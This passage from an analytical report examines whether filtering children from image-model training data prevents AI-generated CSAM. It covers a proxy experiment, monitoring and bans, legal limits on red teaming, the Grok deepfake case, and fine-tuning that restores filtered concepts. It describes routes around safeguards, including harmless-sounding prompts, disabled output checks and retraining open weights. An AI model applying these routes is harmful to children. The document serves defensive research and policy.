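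An average error of five or six years is a serious problem around the age of 18. OpenAI's 2021 filter only had to detect people, and it missed fewer than 1% of them. Telling a 16-year-old from a 20-year-old is much harder, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes accuracy as collapsing in adolescence. The model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) was off by only 0.75 years for children up to five, but it tended to overestimate the ages of young people in general. A filter with that bias would misclassify many teenagers as adults and leave them in the data.

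A developer can compensate for errors in age estimation by removing everyone who looks younger than, say, 25. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software this way. NIST's *bynn 000*, a results page for one such product, defines a "false positive" as a young person whom the software judges to be older than the limit. For a child filter, that would be a miss. The lowest false-positive rate in the May 2026 results for a limit of 25 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

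That is much better than 6.1%, but NIST uses photographs of faces, not crowded beaches or cartoons. A limit of 25 would also remove many pictures of young adults. Even if a detector missed only 1.7% of the child pictures in CC3M, about 2,700 would remain.

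## Testing a filter without producing illegal images

A researcher in the United States or Britain who tested a child filter directly, by asking the filtered model for AI-generated CSAM many times and counting the successes, would risk prosecution. Making such pictures is generally a crime there, even for a safety test. Creţu and colleagues therefore tested how often a filtered model could draw a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They also needed a definition of success that would work for any target, legal or not.

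### The security game

They took the idea from cryptography, where researchers often describe an attack as a game between an attacker and whoever built the system. Here the attacker is a user who wants AI-generated CSAM and the builder is the model's developer. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker alters the model or leaves it as it is.
2. The attacker picks a prompt, and the picture starts from random noise.
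3. The model produces a picture.
4. The attacker checks the picture against a list of wanted properties and wins if it has all of them.

In the simplest version, the only entry on the list is whether the picture is CSAM. Offenders may also want a photographic look, a certain age or the likeness of a particular child. Each extra demand makes the game harder to win, so a filter that fails in the simplest version might still make a model less useful to some offenders.

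Nobody can establish the ideal result, that every attacker would fail. The theory of image models is too immature for a proof, and there are too many combinations of prompt and noise to try them all. Creţu and colleagues therefore ask how long a particular attacker, with a particular way of altering and prompting the model, would need to succeed.

Let r be the chance that a single attempt wins. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

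1 − (1 − r)^n

The query count, Q, is the smallest n for which this probability reaches 95%. A Q of 12, for example, means that r is between about 0.221 and 0.238, so more than one picture in five shows what the attacker asked for. With r at 0.221, the chance of at least one success is 22% after one attempt, 53% after three, 93.6% after eleven, and just over 95% after twelve.

| Chance of success per attempt (r) | Query count (Q) |
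|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 0.221 | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

When r is small, Q is roughly 3 divided by r. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Someone who notices which requests work and repeats them will need fewer attempts.

To turn attempts into time, let t1 be the time it takes to alter the model and t2 the time it takes to make and check one picture. The defence holds against this attacker if:

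t1 + t2 × Q ≥ t_max

The developer chooses t_max, the length of time the model should withstand attack. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example. If making and checking a picture takes ten seconds, a Q of 12 takes two minutes. Reaching 20 years through attempts alone would require a Q of about 63 million, which means fewer than one picture in 21 million could succeed. Even then, an attacker with a hundred machines could make those 63 million attempts in about ten weeks.

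### Why closed and open models need different protection

Users of a closed-weight model normally can't alter it, so t1 is zero and protection depends entirely on Q being very large. The provider can slow each attempt or limit the number per user, but Creţu and colleagues point out that an attacker can open several accounts. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, the relevant Q is that of the fine-tuned model.

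A large Q does little to protect an open-weight model if someone can quickly alter the model to lower Q. Protection then depends on a large t1. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a successful alteration should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Existing methods take less than an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply, so the researchers treat t1 as negligible and compare models by Q alone. One person can also alter the model once and share the result, which gives others a t1 of practically zero.

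### How the experiment worked

Creţu and colleagues trained their own filtered and unfiltered models, because any two they could have downloaded would also have differed in design, data and training. They chose an early, widely used open design. For each of two datasets, CC3M and the much larger LAION-Face, they trained one model on the full dataset and another on what remained after the child filter.

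The researchers trained the filtered and unfiltered models identically apart from the filter, with the same starting weights, data order and random noise. Given the same prompt and starting noise, the models often draw nearly the same scene, with similar clothes and background, but the filtered model draws an older person. This makes it much easier to attribute a difference to the filter.

Like most developers, the researchers reused text and compression components trained on unfiltered data, so the experiment tests filtering as a developer would probably do it, not filtering applied to every component.

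The researchers then took the role of an attacker. They prompted the unfiltered model for a baseline and gave the filtered one the same kinds of prompts. They also used software to search for more effective prompts, and fine-tuned the filtered model on pictures of children. They generated 2,400 pictures for these tests, including 900 from each filtered model with ordinary prompts.

The researchers recruited 1,135 adults to judge the results through Prolific, a website for paid survey work, and told them they were taking part in a general study of image labelling. Each rater saw 12 pictures, all from the same test, so that nobody could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. For each picture, raters gave their confidence that it showed a child wearing glasses, on a scale from −3 to 3, estimated the age of the youngest person, and said whether the picture looked like a photograph.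 Each picture received about five ratings.

To calculate Q, Creţu and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as a success and took the average as r. A picture that convinced two raters out of five contributed two successes and three failures. Counting each rater separately is a sensible way to handle disagreement, because a real attacker is also one person with one opinion. But a rating of 1 means only "slightly confident". If the researchers had counted only very confident ratings as successes, r would have been lower and Q higher for both filtered and unfiltered models.

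Testing whether a filtered model could learn to draw a particular child needed more caution. The researchers used eight public pictures of each of three child actors, taken from the children's social media accounts. They thought it would be unethical to show strangers the results without the children's consent, so five raters from their own team judged 120 pictures. They did not publish the pictures or name the actors, and said they would delete the models. They later questioned whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead of using the social media pictures, and wrote that ideally they would have asked the children and their parents.

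### Can glasses stand in for sexual content?

CSAM combines "child" with "sexually explicit conduct", and the proxy replaces the second with "wearing glasses". Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. The comparison also assumes that the training data contains many people in glasses, just as an ordinary web dataset contains plenty of nudity.

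The two tasks still differ a lot. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and the people in the test pictures have visible faces and are dressed if their bodies show. CSAM can involve particular poses, and some of it shows no face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model may be better at one task than the other, but they can't legally check. The experiment also can't show whether a filter affects pictures without faces more or less than it affects portraits.

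Another reason the proxy may be too easy is that some of the children the filter missed were probably wearing glasses, so the filtered models may have trained on a few examples of the exact combination in the test. A developer who had removed all known CSAM would leave far fewer examples of the real target, so the model would have to rely more on composition.

Both points suggest that the true Q for CSAM could be higher than the Q for glasses, at least for models this small.

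Model size probably has the opposite effect. Creţu and colleagues could not afford to train at commercial scale, so they trained each model for five days on four graphics processors, and the models produced pictures only 256 pixels wide. They argue that this was enough to measure the change a filter makes, because a model only needs to draw recognisable children for that purpose. Raters did see children in glasses in many of the pictures, even those from filtered models.

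They also expect a filter to work less well on a larger dataset, because the same detector misses more pictures of children and a model trained on more data generally combines what it has learned better. On this reasoning, the CC3M result is an upper limit on how hard the same filter would make an attacker's task with a bigger model. With ordinary prompts, Q was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model, which fits the prediction.

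But the two datasets also differ in other ways, any of which could have lowered Q. Every picture in LAION-Face has a detectable face, a larger share of its pictures show children, and the filter missed a larger share of those pictures than it did in CC3M. Creţu and colleagues also trained only one model with this filter on each dataset, so some of the gap between 12 and 9 could be chance. The argument about leftover pictures is convincing without that comparison, but nobody has measured how quickly the protection shrinks as datasets grow.

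A harder proxy, such as one involving the whole body, would answer some of these objections. It would also cost more, because the unfiltered model has to be able to draw the proxy, and that may take a larger dataset. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers used a different proxy, a cartoon creature that first appeared after an existing model had finished training, so the training data could not have contained any pictures of it.

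Thorn suggests a simpler indirect check. According to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a model that can draw both a child and a nude adult should be assumed capable of combining them. A tester can check for each ability separately without making anything illegal. The result is a useful warning, but it is only a yes or no, unlike the number the security game gives, so it can't show how much harder a filter has made the combination.

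The glasses experiment is therefore good evidence about whether this kind of filter removes a model's ability to draw children and combine them with something else, but poor evidence about exactly how many attempts an offender would need.

### A low Q can show failure, but a high Q can't prove safety

If one attacker succeeds within a dozen attempts, the defence has failed against that attacker, and no further test can change that. A high Q is much harder to interpret because it applies only to the prompts and alterations that someone tried, and another person may think of a better one.

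Even for a single strategy, a test can support only a limited claim. Suppose a tester generates 900 pictures and none shows the target. The tester can then be 95% confident that r is below about 0.33%, which corresponds to a Q of 900. At ten seconds a picture, an attacker could generate 900 pictures in two and a half hours. To support a claim that an attacker would need 20 years, the tester would need about 63 million failures in a row.

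Creţu and colleagues also doubt that any particular Q would be high enough to discourage offenders, who already break the law and use sophisticated methods to find and share material. Offenders can pool money for computing power, and waiting days for a picture may seem less risky to them than obtaining a real one. Since it may be impossible to decide whether some pictures count as CSAM, the researchers suggest that developers aim to make a model unattractive to offenders. But that requires knowing what offenders find useful, and the studies of their collections are old.

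### What the law lets testers do

Safety teams usually test for dangerous abilities by red teaming, which means attacking their own system as an adversary would. When the ability being tested is generating CSAM, a successful attack produces an illegal image.

Mithani reported that, as of September 2025, no US federal law protected companies or researchers who ran such tests. Arkansas and some other states had made exceptions for adversarial testing in their own laws, but a state exception does not protect anyone from federal prosecution. The Seventh Circuit's August 2026 ruling is unlikely to help much, because it concerns private possession at home and leaves the charge of producing images in place.

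Legal uncertainty slows testing and discourages some people from doing it at all. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When a Thorn model performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM.

Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote a Stanford report on the subject in July 2025, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour law that would shield companies from prosecution for these tests. The Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for good-faith computer security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one at any time. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would be hard to extend to the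 whole industry.

The main danger of a safe harbour is that an offender could pose as a tester. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a particular company's employees and contractors. That would exclude impostors but could also exclude independent academics, unless a company hired them.

Britain has gone further, but its planned defences for testers still depend on regulations. Companies there were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM or faced significant legal risk, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating defences for authorised testers. These could cover testing whether someone has built or adapted a model to make prohibited material, and whether an ordinary model can make it.

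Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the power protects a tester only after both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has then authorised the tester. There was no public sign of such regulations by early December 2026. A developer should check the official list of statutory instruments and get an authorisation before running any test that depends on the defence.

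The defence could cover altering a model as well as prompting it. This matters for open-weight models, because measuring t1 directly would mean trying to turn the model into a tool for making CSAM. The same Act makes it an offence to make or possess such a tool, though the offence had not yet come into force in August 2026. The testing defence can apply to this offence and to the older offences of making and possessing indecent photographs of children.

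The government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that AI developers and charities such as the IWF could become authorised testers. The government could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees to recover its costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations could also make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), the government planned a group to work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting the researchers' wellbeing.

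Authorised testers could measure r for the real target and check whether glasses were a fair substitute for it. They would probably need smaller samples, because they couldn't show illegal images to a thousand paid volunteers and a few trained analysts would have to judge them all.

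## What filtering adds when the weights stay closed

Filtering children out of the training data makes misuse somewhat harder for people who can only send prompts. In the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, such a user needed about 2 attempts to get an image of a child wearing glasses, the harmless stand-in for CSAM, from an unfiltered model and 9 to 12 from a filtered one. This is a weak barrier on its own, but it is more useful on a service that monitors its users, because each extra attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the misuse.

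### What changed for prompt-only users

The table gives Q, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success, and the average age raters assigned to the children in successful pictures.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Q, no filter | about 2 | about 2 |
| Q, filter, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Q, filter, prompts improved by software | 9 | 7 |
| Average age, no filter | 7.6 | 7.4 |
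| Average age, filter, ordinary prompts | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average age, filter, prompts improved by software | 14.6 | 13.9 |

The unfiltered baseline comes from only 100 pictures per dataset, so the true figure could easily be 3. Either way, the filter increased the number of attempts needed several times over. That is less protection than the increase suggests, since even twelve attempts take only minutes.

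Raters also became much less confident that a picture showed a child in glasses. On a scale from −3 to 3, their confidence fell by 2.38 points on CC3M and 2.06 on LAION-Face after the researchers adjusted for differences in quality and style, and both drops are far too large to be chance. On CC3M, a typical rating moved from "slightly confident" that the picture showed such a child to roughly "slightly confident" that it didn't.

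But confidence in the typical picture is a poor guide to safety, because an attacker can throw away ten failures and keep the eleventh picture. That is why Creţu and colleagues could find that filtering had a large, statistically solid effect on confidence and still conclude that getting the target from a filtered model was easy.

The software search recovered part of what the filter had taken away, reducing the drop in confidence to 1.88 points on CC3M and 1.75 on LAION-Face. The researchers tried only one search program. A better one would presumably lower Q further, so a determined person could need fewer attempts than the 9 and 7 found here.

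### Does it help that the children look older?

After adjusting for quality and style, the children from filtered models looked 7.89 years older on CC3M and 7.26 years older on LAION-Face. When software improved the prompts, the gap was still about 6.5 years.

Creţu and colleagues did not test why this happens. One likely reason is that detectors confuse older teenagers with adults, so more pictures of teenagers than of small children survive the filter. The training data also still includes plenty of young adults, so a model prompted for a child may draw the most similar people it was trained on.

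A sexual image of a 15-year-old is legally CSAM, just as one of a 7-year-old is. Some US states set heavier penalties when the child is younger, but shifting a model's output from younger children to teenagers does not make the images legal, and it gives teenagers no protection.

Filtering may give some protection to younger children. Research on real photographs has found that offenders differ in the ages they look for, and the Q of 12 counts any picture in which a rater saw a child, including one who looked 17. If only a quarter of the filtered model's successes looked younger than 12, the success rate for that age group would be about 5.5% per attempt instead of 22%, and Q would be 53 instead of 12. The quarter is invented, because the researchers did not publish Q by age. At ten seconds each, 53 attempts would still take only about nine minutes.

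A training-data filter that pushes apparent ages towards 18 may also make illegal pictures harder for the provider to catch, though nobody has tested this. Many services check finished pictures before users receive them, and software can recognise a 7-year-old much more reliably than it can tell a 15-year-old from an adult. A provider can avoid the problem by blocking all sexual pictures, unless its service allows adult sexual content.

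Filtered models also produced more doll-like or painted pictures for some prompts. This shouldn't be counted as further protection, because earlier research suggests that some offenders prefer fictional-looking images, which they think carry less legal risk.

The age shift is therefore a partial benefit for younger children. It is no reason to relax any other safeguard.

### Why a few extra attempts matter more on a monitored service

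On an unmonitored service, a filter like this one only delays an attacker, who can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Monitoring gives the provider a chance to close the attacker's account before that happens.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let d be the chance that the provider blocks an attempt and closes the account, and let r be the chance that an attempt succeeds if it gets through. An attempt that gets through but gives the wrong picture just leads to another try. The chance of success before a ban is then:

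(1 − d) × r / (d + (1 − d) × r)

The numerator is the chance that an attempt gets through and succeeds. The denominator is the chance that an attempt ends in either a ban or a success.

This comparison assumes r = 0.78 for the unfiltered model, the lowest rate that gives a Q of 2, and r = 0.22 for the filtered CC3M model. If d is 0.2, the filter lowers the chance of success before a ban from about 76% to 47%, because an account has a 64% chance of surviving two attempts but only a 7% chance of surviving twelve.

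An attacker who opens three accounts has about an 85% chance of success against the filtered model, which is higher than the chance with one account against an unfiltered model.

| Chance that an attempt ends the account (d) | Success before a ban, no filter | Success before a ban, filter | Accounts for a 95% chance, no filter | Accounts for a 95% chance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
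| 0.2 | 76% | 47% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 18% | 6 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 2% | 37 | 125 |

In this model, the filter adds no protection without monitoring and adds more as monitoring improves. It forces the attacker to find two more accounts when d is 0.2 and 88 more when d is 0.9. Finding 88 is a serious nuisance if each account needs a new phone number or payment card.

These results are calculated from assumed numbers, not measured. The two values of r come from small models and a harmless proxy, and d is a guess. Attempts are also not really independent. A person who finds a request that isn't caught can repeat it, which lowers d over time, while a provider that links a new account to a banned one can raise d.

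No one has tested the combination. Creţu and colleagues studied filtering by itself and list its effect alongside other defences as an open question.

### What else a provider can add

DALL-E 2 combined a training-data filter with prompt blocking, checks on generated images and account suspensions. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI changed how much it relied on each of these safeguards.

In 2022, OpenAI argued for removing too much from the training data rather than too little. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company partly reversed that approach. It loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for the categories that worried it most, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and made the model less biased against drawing women, who had appeared in a disproportionate share of the removed pictures.

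The early DALL-E 3 could still make pictures with nudity or sexual content, and OpenAI relied on other layers to stop them:

- ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the image model, could refuse them.
- Classifiers checked users' messages, and blocklists caught particular terms.
- ChatGPT rewrote each prompt, partly to bring it within the rules.
- Another classifier checked the finished picture.

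Testers found that harmless-sounding wording could get past the checks on prompts, which made the check on the finished picture very important. During development, OpenAI raised the share of sexual or revealing pictures this check caught in one test from 73.5% to 93.9%. In a set of 64 hard cases, many with only a small offensive area, the number caught rose from one to 50.

In another test, the improved classifier caught 88.1% of the pictures it should have caught, but it also flagged 10.4% of harmless ones. If it flagged ordinary users' pictures at that rate, someone who made ten innocent pictures would have about a two-in-three chance of having at least one flagged. A provider can quietly block a picture because of a flag, but can't reasonably ban the user on that evidence.

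So blocks will usually be much more common than bans, and the model above can treat them separately. If the chance of a ban stays at 20% per attempt but the service blocks 94% of attempts, the chance of success before a ban drops from 76% to 19% without the data filter. Adding the filter lowers it to 6%. The 94% comes from a test on sexual content in general, and the check might do better or worse on CSAM. Still, on these numbers, a good check on finished pictures reduces the chance of success more than the child filter does, and using both reduces it further.

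That helps to explain OpenAI's choice. A provider that checks every picture can accept a looser data filter to get a better model. The developer of an open-weight model can't make that trade because it can't enforce such checks. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the looser and stricter filters, so its decision is evidence of one company's judgement, not of how much the change reduced safety.

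*Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes similar layers at Runway, which makes AI video tools. Runway keeps sexual content out of its training data, whether it shows minors or adults. It scans everything users upload, and its staff review whatever the scans flag. It permanently bans users who break its rule against sexualising children. Runway sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. Both Runway and OpenAI filter their data for sexual material, not for children, so neither company's experience shows how child filtering works in a commercial product.

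OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) set out an equally strict policy of banning anyone who tried to generate or upload CSAM and reporting them to NCMEC. The company acknowledged that some banned users return with new accounts, and said its investigators look for them.

People who reach a model through another company's app are harder to trace, because the provider may see only the app's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to attach a stable, scrambled identifier to each user's requests, so that the provider or the developer can trace misuse to one person instead of cutting off the whole app. This works only if the app makes it hard for the same person to register twice.

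In November 2026, OpenAI added a gentler first response to people who seek CSAM in ChatGPT. The service shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, according to Business Standard. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account and a report to the police. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* adds that OpenAI's help page does not fix the pause at 24 hours, and that users can appeal. The measures cover personal accounts on the web and on phones, but not business and school workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps. People who haven't signed in may also see a warning.

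A day's pause does little to deter a determined offender. If every detected attempt led only to a pause, and the other numbers stayed as in the first calculation, an attacker would wait out about one pause on average before succeeding against the filtered model. Almost all the deterrence would have to come from the escalation. But the warning also helps people who might still stop, by directing them to specialist help. Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026) reports that the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, says its helpline already hears often from people referred by a chatbot.

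OpenAI released a new image classifier at the same time. It looks for abuse images that are not yet in any database and separately indicates whether AI may have made them. In the company's test on pictures that users had uploaded, it flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool and found about as much abuse, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. At one early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence alerts as new abuse material. That is accurate enough to save reviewers a lot of time, but not to replace them. Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free, so a small provider no longer has to build its own.

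Despite such layers, researchers in 2026 got leading services to produce prohibited explicit images in about 13% of attempts, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*.

### Grok and the failure to enforce limits

A provider that keeps its model's weights closed can enforce limits, but it may choose not to. The clearest example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is available on its own or inside the social network X.

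In late December 2025, xAI added a button to X for editing pictures, including those posted by other people. Users soon turned photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The company says it learned of this on 28 December and began to investigate the same day. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened its own inquiry in January and published its findings in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

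The scale is uncertain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's pictures and judged that 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The commissioner took no position on the totals but concluded that such images were present, which the companies did not deny. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a count of CSAM, but it is not one, because "sexualised" is broader than the legal definition of CSAM.

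According to the commissioner's findings, the provider had control but used little of it. X had removed 126 posts by early March in response to reports from Canadian users. For the separate Grok app, xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images. The commissioner rejected the companies' argument that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. In the final ruling, the commissioner found that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law and that their response had been insufficient. By June 2026 the companies had several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked.

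The commissioner also asked xAI to suspend the image tool until it could show that its safeguards would stop sexualised deepfakes. xAI refused but agreed to quarterly reports and outside audits, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The commissioner cannot compel the company, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has called for a law that would let it issue orders and fines.

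Britain's regulator, Ofcom, was still deciding in October 2026 whether X had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate how people made illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in part. After Ofcom got involved, the company blocked people from using the app to make or view pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It later blocked users in Britain from making or viewing pornographic images in the app. No one could impose either block on a model that people had already downloaded. The company could have imposed both before launch.

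Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people with the new limits in place, even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had filed beforehand assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

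The Grok case tests enforcement and can't show whether data filtering works. Vergnolle mentions unproven accusations that xAI trained its model on CSAM.

The case does expose a gap in the experimental evidence, though, because Creţu and colleagues tested only pictures made from text. A model working from text alone has to supply the child's appearance from what it has learned, whereas a photograph being edited already contains it. Child filtering may therefore do much less against editing than a Q of 9 or 12 suggests, and a provider that offers editing should not rely on the text-only results. GLIDE (filtered), an early OpenAI model whose training data was filtered to remove people, could still edit existing pictures. Removing adult sexual content might help more, since a model trained on little nudity has less to add to the photograph, but that too needs testing.

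### Fine-tuning as a service

A provider that sells fine-tuning gives up part of the advantage of closed weights, because training on a customer's pictures may undo the effect of the data filter. The provider still hosts the fine-tuned model, so it can keep checking prompts and pictures and closing accounts.

A provider that relies on child filtering would have to check customers' fine-tuning pictures for any children at all, not just for known CSAM, because legal photographs of children can teach the model to draw children again. This is easier than filtering the original training data, because fine-tuning sets are small enough for a person to look through and the provider knows who sent them. The provider could also refuse to fine-tune on pictures of people, but that would turn away some legitimate customers, such as a publisher that wants the same child character on every page of a picture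 book.

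## What is left of the protection once the weights are released

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer count attempts at misuse or close accounts, so monitoring no longer backs up the filtering of children from the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also describes checks on finished pictures as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

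The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once its weights are released. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to one of OpenAI's closed models flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight language model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible for this reason.

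Websites that host models can remove them, but copies tend to reappear. In May 2025, one large site banned models that imitate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another site, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated takedown requests.

After release, the only protection left is the filter's effect on the weights, and users can retrain those.

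### How much fine-tuning restores

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary pictures of children and then repeated the test with children wearing glasses. The table compares the filtered models, before and after fine-tuning, with an unfiltered model. The confidence and age figures are adjusted for differences in style and quality.

| Compared with no filter | CC3M, filtered | CC3M, filtered and fine-tuned | LAION-Face, filtered | LAION-Face, filtered and fine-tuned |
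|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts needed | about 10 | 1 | about 7 | 0 |
| Drop in raters' confidence (points) | 2.38 | 0.90 | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| How much older the children looked (years) | 7.9 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Fine-tuning therefore removed almost all of the extra difficulty and more than half of the age gap. The remaining differences in confidence and age are statistically significant but matter little in practice to someone who needs only two or three attempts.

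The researchers did not fine-tune the unfiltered model they used for comparison, and doing so might have improved its results. The test therefore shows that fine-tuning can make up for the filter, but not that the two models would perform equally if both were fine-tuned with the same effort. However, the unfiltered model already needed only about two attempts, which leaves little room for improvement.

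The test with the three child actors was fairer in this respect, because the researchers adapted both the filtered and the unfiltered models to each child. The raters' judgements of whether the pictures showed a child in glasses, and whether the child was recognisable as the actor, did not differ significantly between the filtered and unfiltered models.

That test was small and could have missed a modest effect, though it would probably have detected a large one. On CC3M, the results are consistent with the filter lowering raters' confidence by at most about 0.8 points, a third of the drop it caused when users could only send prompts. On LAION-Face, raters were slightly more confident about the filtered model's pictures, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Three children are too few to show how much the result varies from child to child.

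This result matters most for real children whose photographs someone already has. Those photographs supply the appearance that the filter was supposed to keep out of the model, so the filter gives these children little or no protection.

### What happens when the filter misses nothing

The filtered models were still trained on thousands of pictures of children that the detector missed. Fine-tuning may have worked so well only because it strengthened what they had already partly learned. To test this, Creţu and colleagues used the cartoon creature that was absent from their chosen model's training data.

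Before fine-tuning, the model failed to draw the creature from its name or from any of 20 written descriptions, with each prompt repeated five times. After fine-tuning on pictures of the creature, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 pictures, which corresponds to a query count of 2.

The creature's name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which could have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled. This took somewhat more extensive retraining, but 85 out of 100 pictures then showed the creature in glasses. Only one researcher labelled the pictures, though people are less likely to disagree about a distinctive cartoon than about a person's age.

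### Why a removed concept is cheap to add back

A child filter removes pictures of children, but most of what a model needs to draw a child is also in other pictures. The model learns about faces, hands, skin, hair and clothes from photographs of adults, and about light, rooms and streets from all kinds of pictures. After filtering, it mainly lacks whatever makes a child look different from an adult, such as the proportions of the face and body, so fine-tuning only has to add that difference.

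Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, showed how much a model can reuse in this way. They trained an image model on about 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. They then fine-tuned it separately for each of 17 artists, using at most a few dozen paintings per artist. Study participants judged its imitations about as good as those of a similarly adapted model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, roughly a third of which contained art.

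The researchers also traced which training pictures contributed most to some of the results. For an imitation of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the fine-tuning set, but for imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top pictures were ordinary photographs. The model had apparently learned much of what it needed for those two styles before it was shown either artist's work.

Once fine-tuning restores a concept, the model can combine it with others. In *Position*, a 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues trained models on separate pictures of people with blonde hair and people in glasses. Given enough training pictures, the models could draw blonde people in glasses without having seen an example. Fine-tuning therefore needs to teach only the missing concept rather than the forbidden combination.

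### Why the researchers say "no protection"

Creţu and colleagues conclude that concept filtering offers open-weight models "no protection". Their time formula shows why. It adds the time spent altering the model to the time spent on attempts. Altering the model takes less than an hour, and with a Q of 3 and ten seconds per picture, the attempts add half a minute. The total is about an hour, compared with about 175,000 hours for the example target of 20 years.

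A better filter can't close that gap. It could greatly raise Q for people who use the model as released, but an attacker can still alter the model and succeed in about an hour.

The claim that filtering gives "no protection" once the weights are released is slightly too strong. It holds for anyone who alters the model or obtains an altered copy, but someone who downloads the filtered model and uses it unchanged still needs the 9 to 12 attempts. Kamachee and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, but they argue that having to fine-tune is a real barrier.

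### Would people come back as easily as a cartoon?

One cartoon creature is weak evidence for a claim about children. The creature has a single fixed design, so a few pictures show nearly everything about it. Children differ in age, build, skin colour and clothing, and a model might need many more examples to draw them in all their variety. But an attacker doesn't need that variety, because a model that can convincingly draw a few kinds of children, or one particular child, is already dangerous.

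Testing with the creature may overstate how well perfect filtering would protect children when users can only send prompts. No ordinary picture closely resembles that exact creature, but a perfectly filtered model would still have seen plenty of 18-year-olds, so a user might get something close to a child by describing a very young-looking adult. The failed prompts are encouraging for closed-weight models, but they don't show that a perfect child filter would stop such requests.

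Neither of the main fine-tuning tests combines a human category with perfect filtering. The models that relearned children had seen some before, and the model that had seen no examples of its subject learned a cartoon. *Opt-In Art* partly fills this gap because it effectively removed a broad category. In a check of 10,000 pictures left after filtering, Ren and colleagues found no paintings, though 71 pictures contained some other kind of art, such as a sculpture or a logo. They also avoided a weakness in the child-filtering experiment by training the compression component from scratch and using a text component that had never learned from pictures. However, an art style mostly changes colours, textures and shapes, while a child has a particular anatomy that has to look right.

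Judging by the three tests together, a perfectly filtered model could very likely learn to draw children quickly, as long as it had already learned to draw adults.

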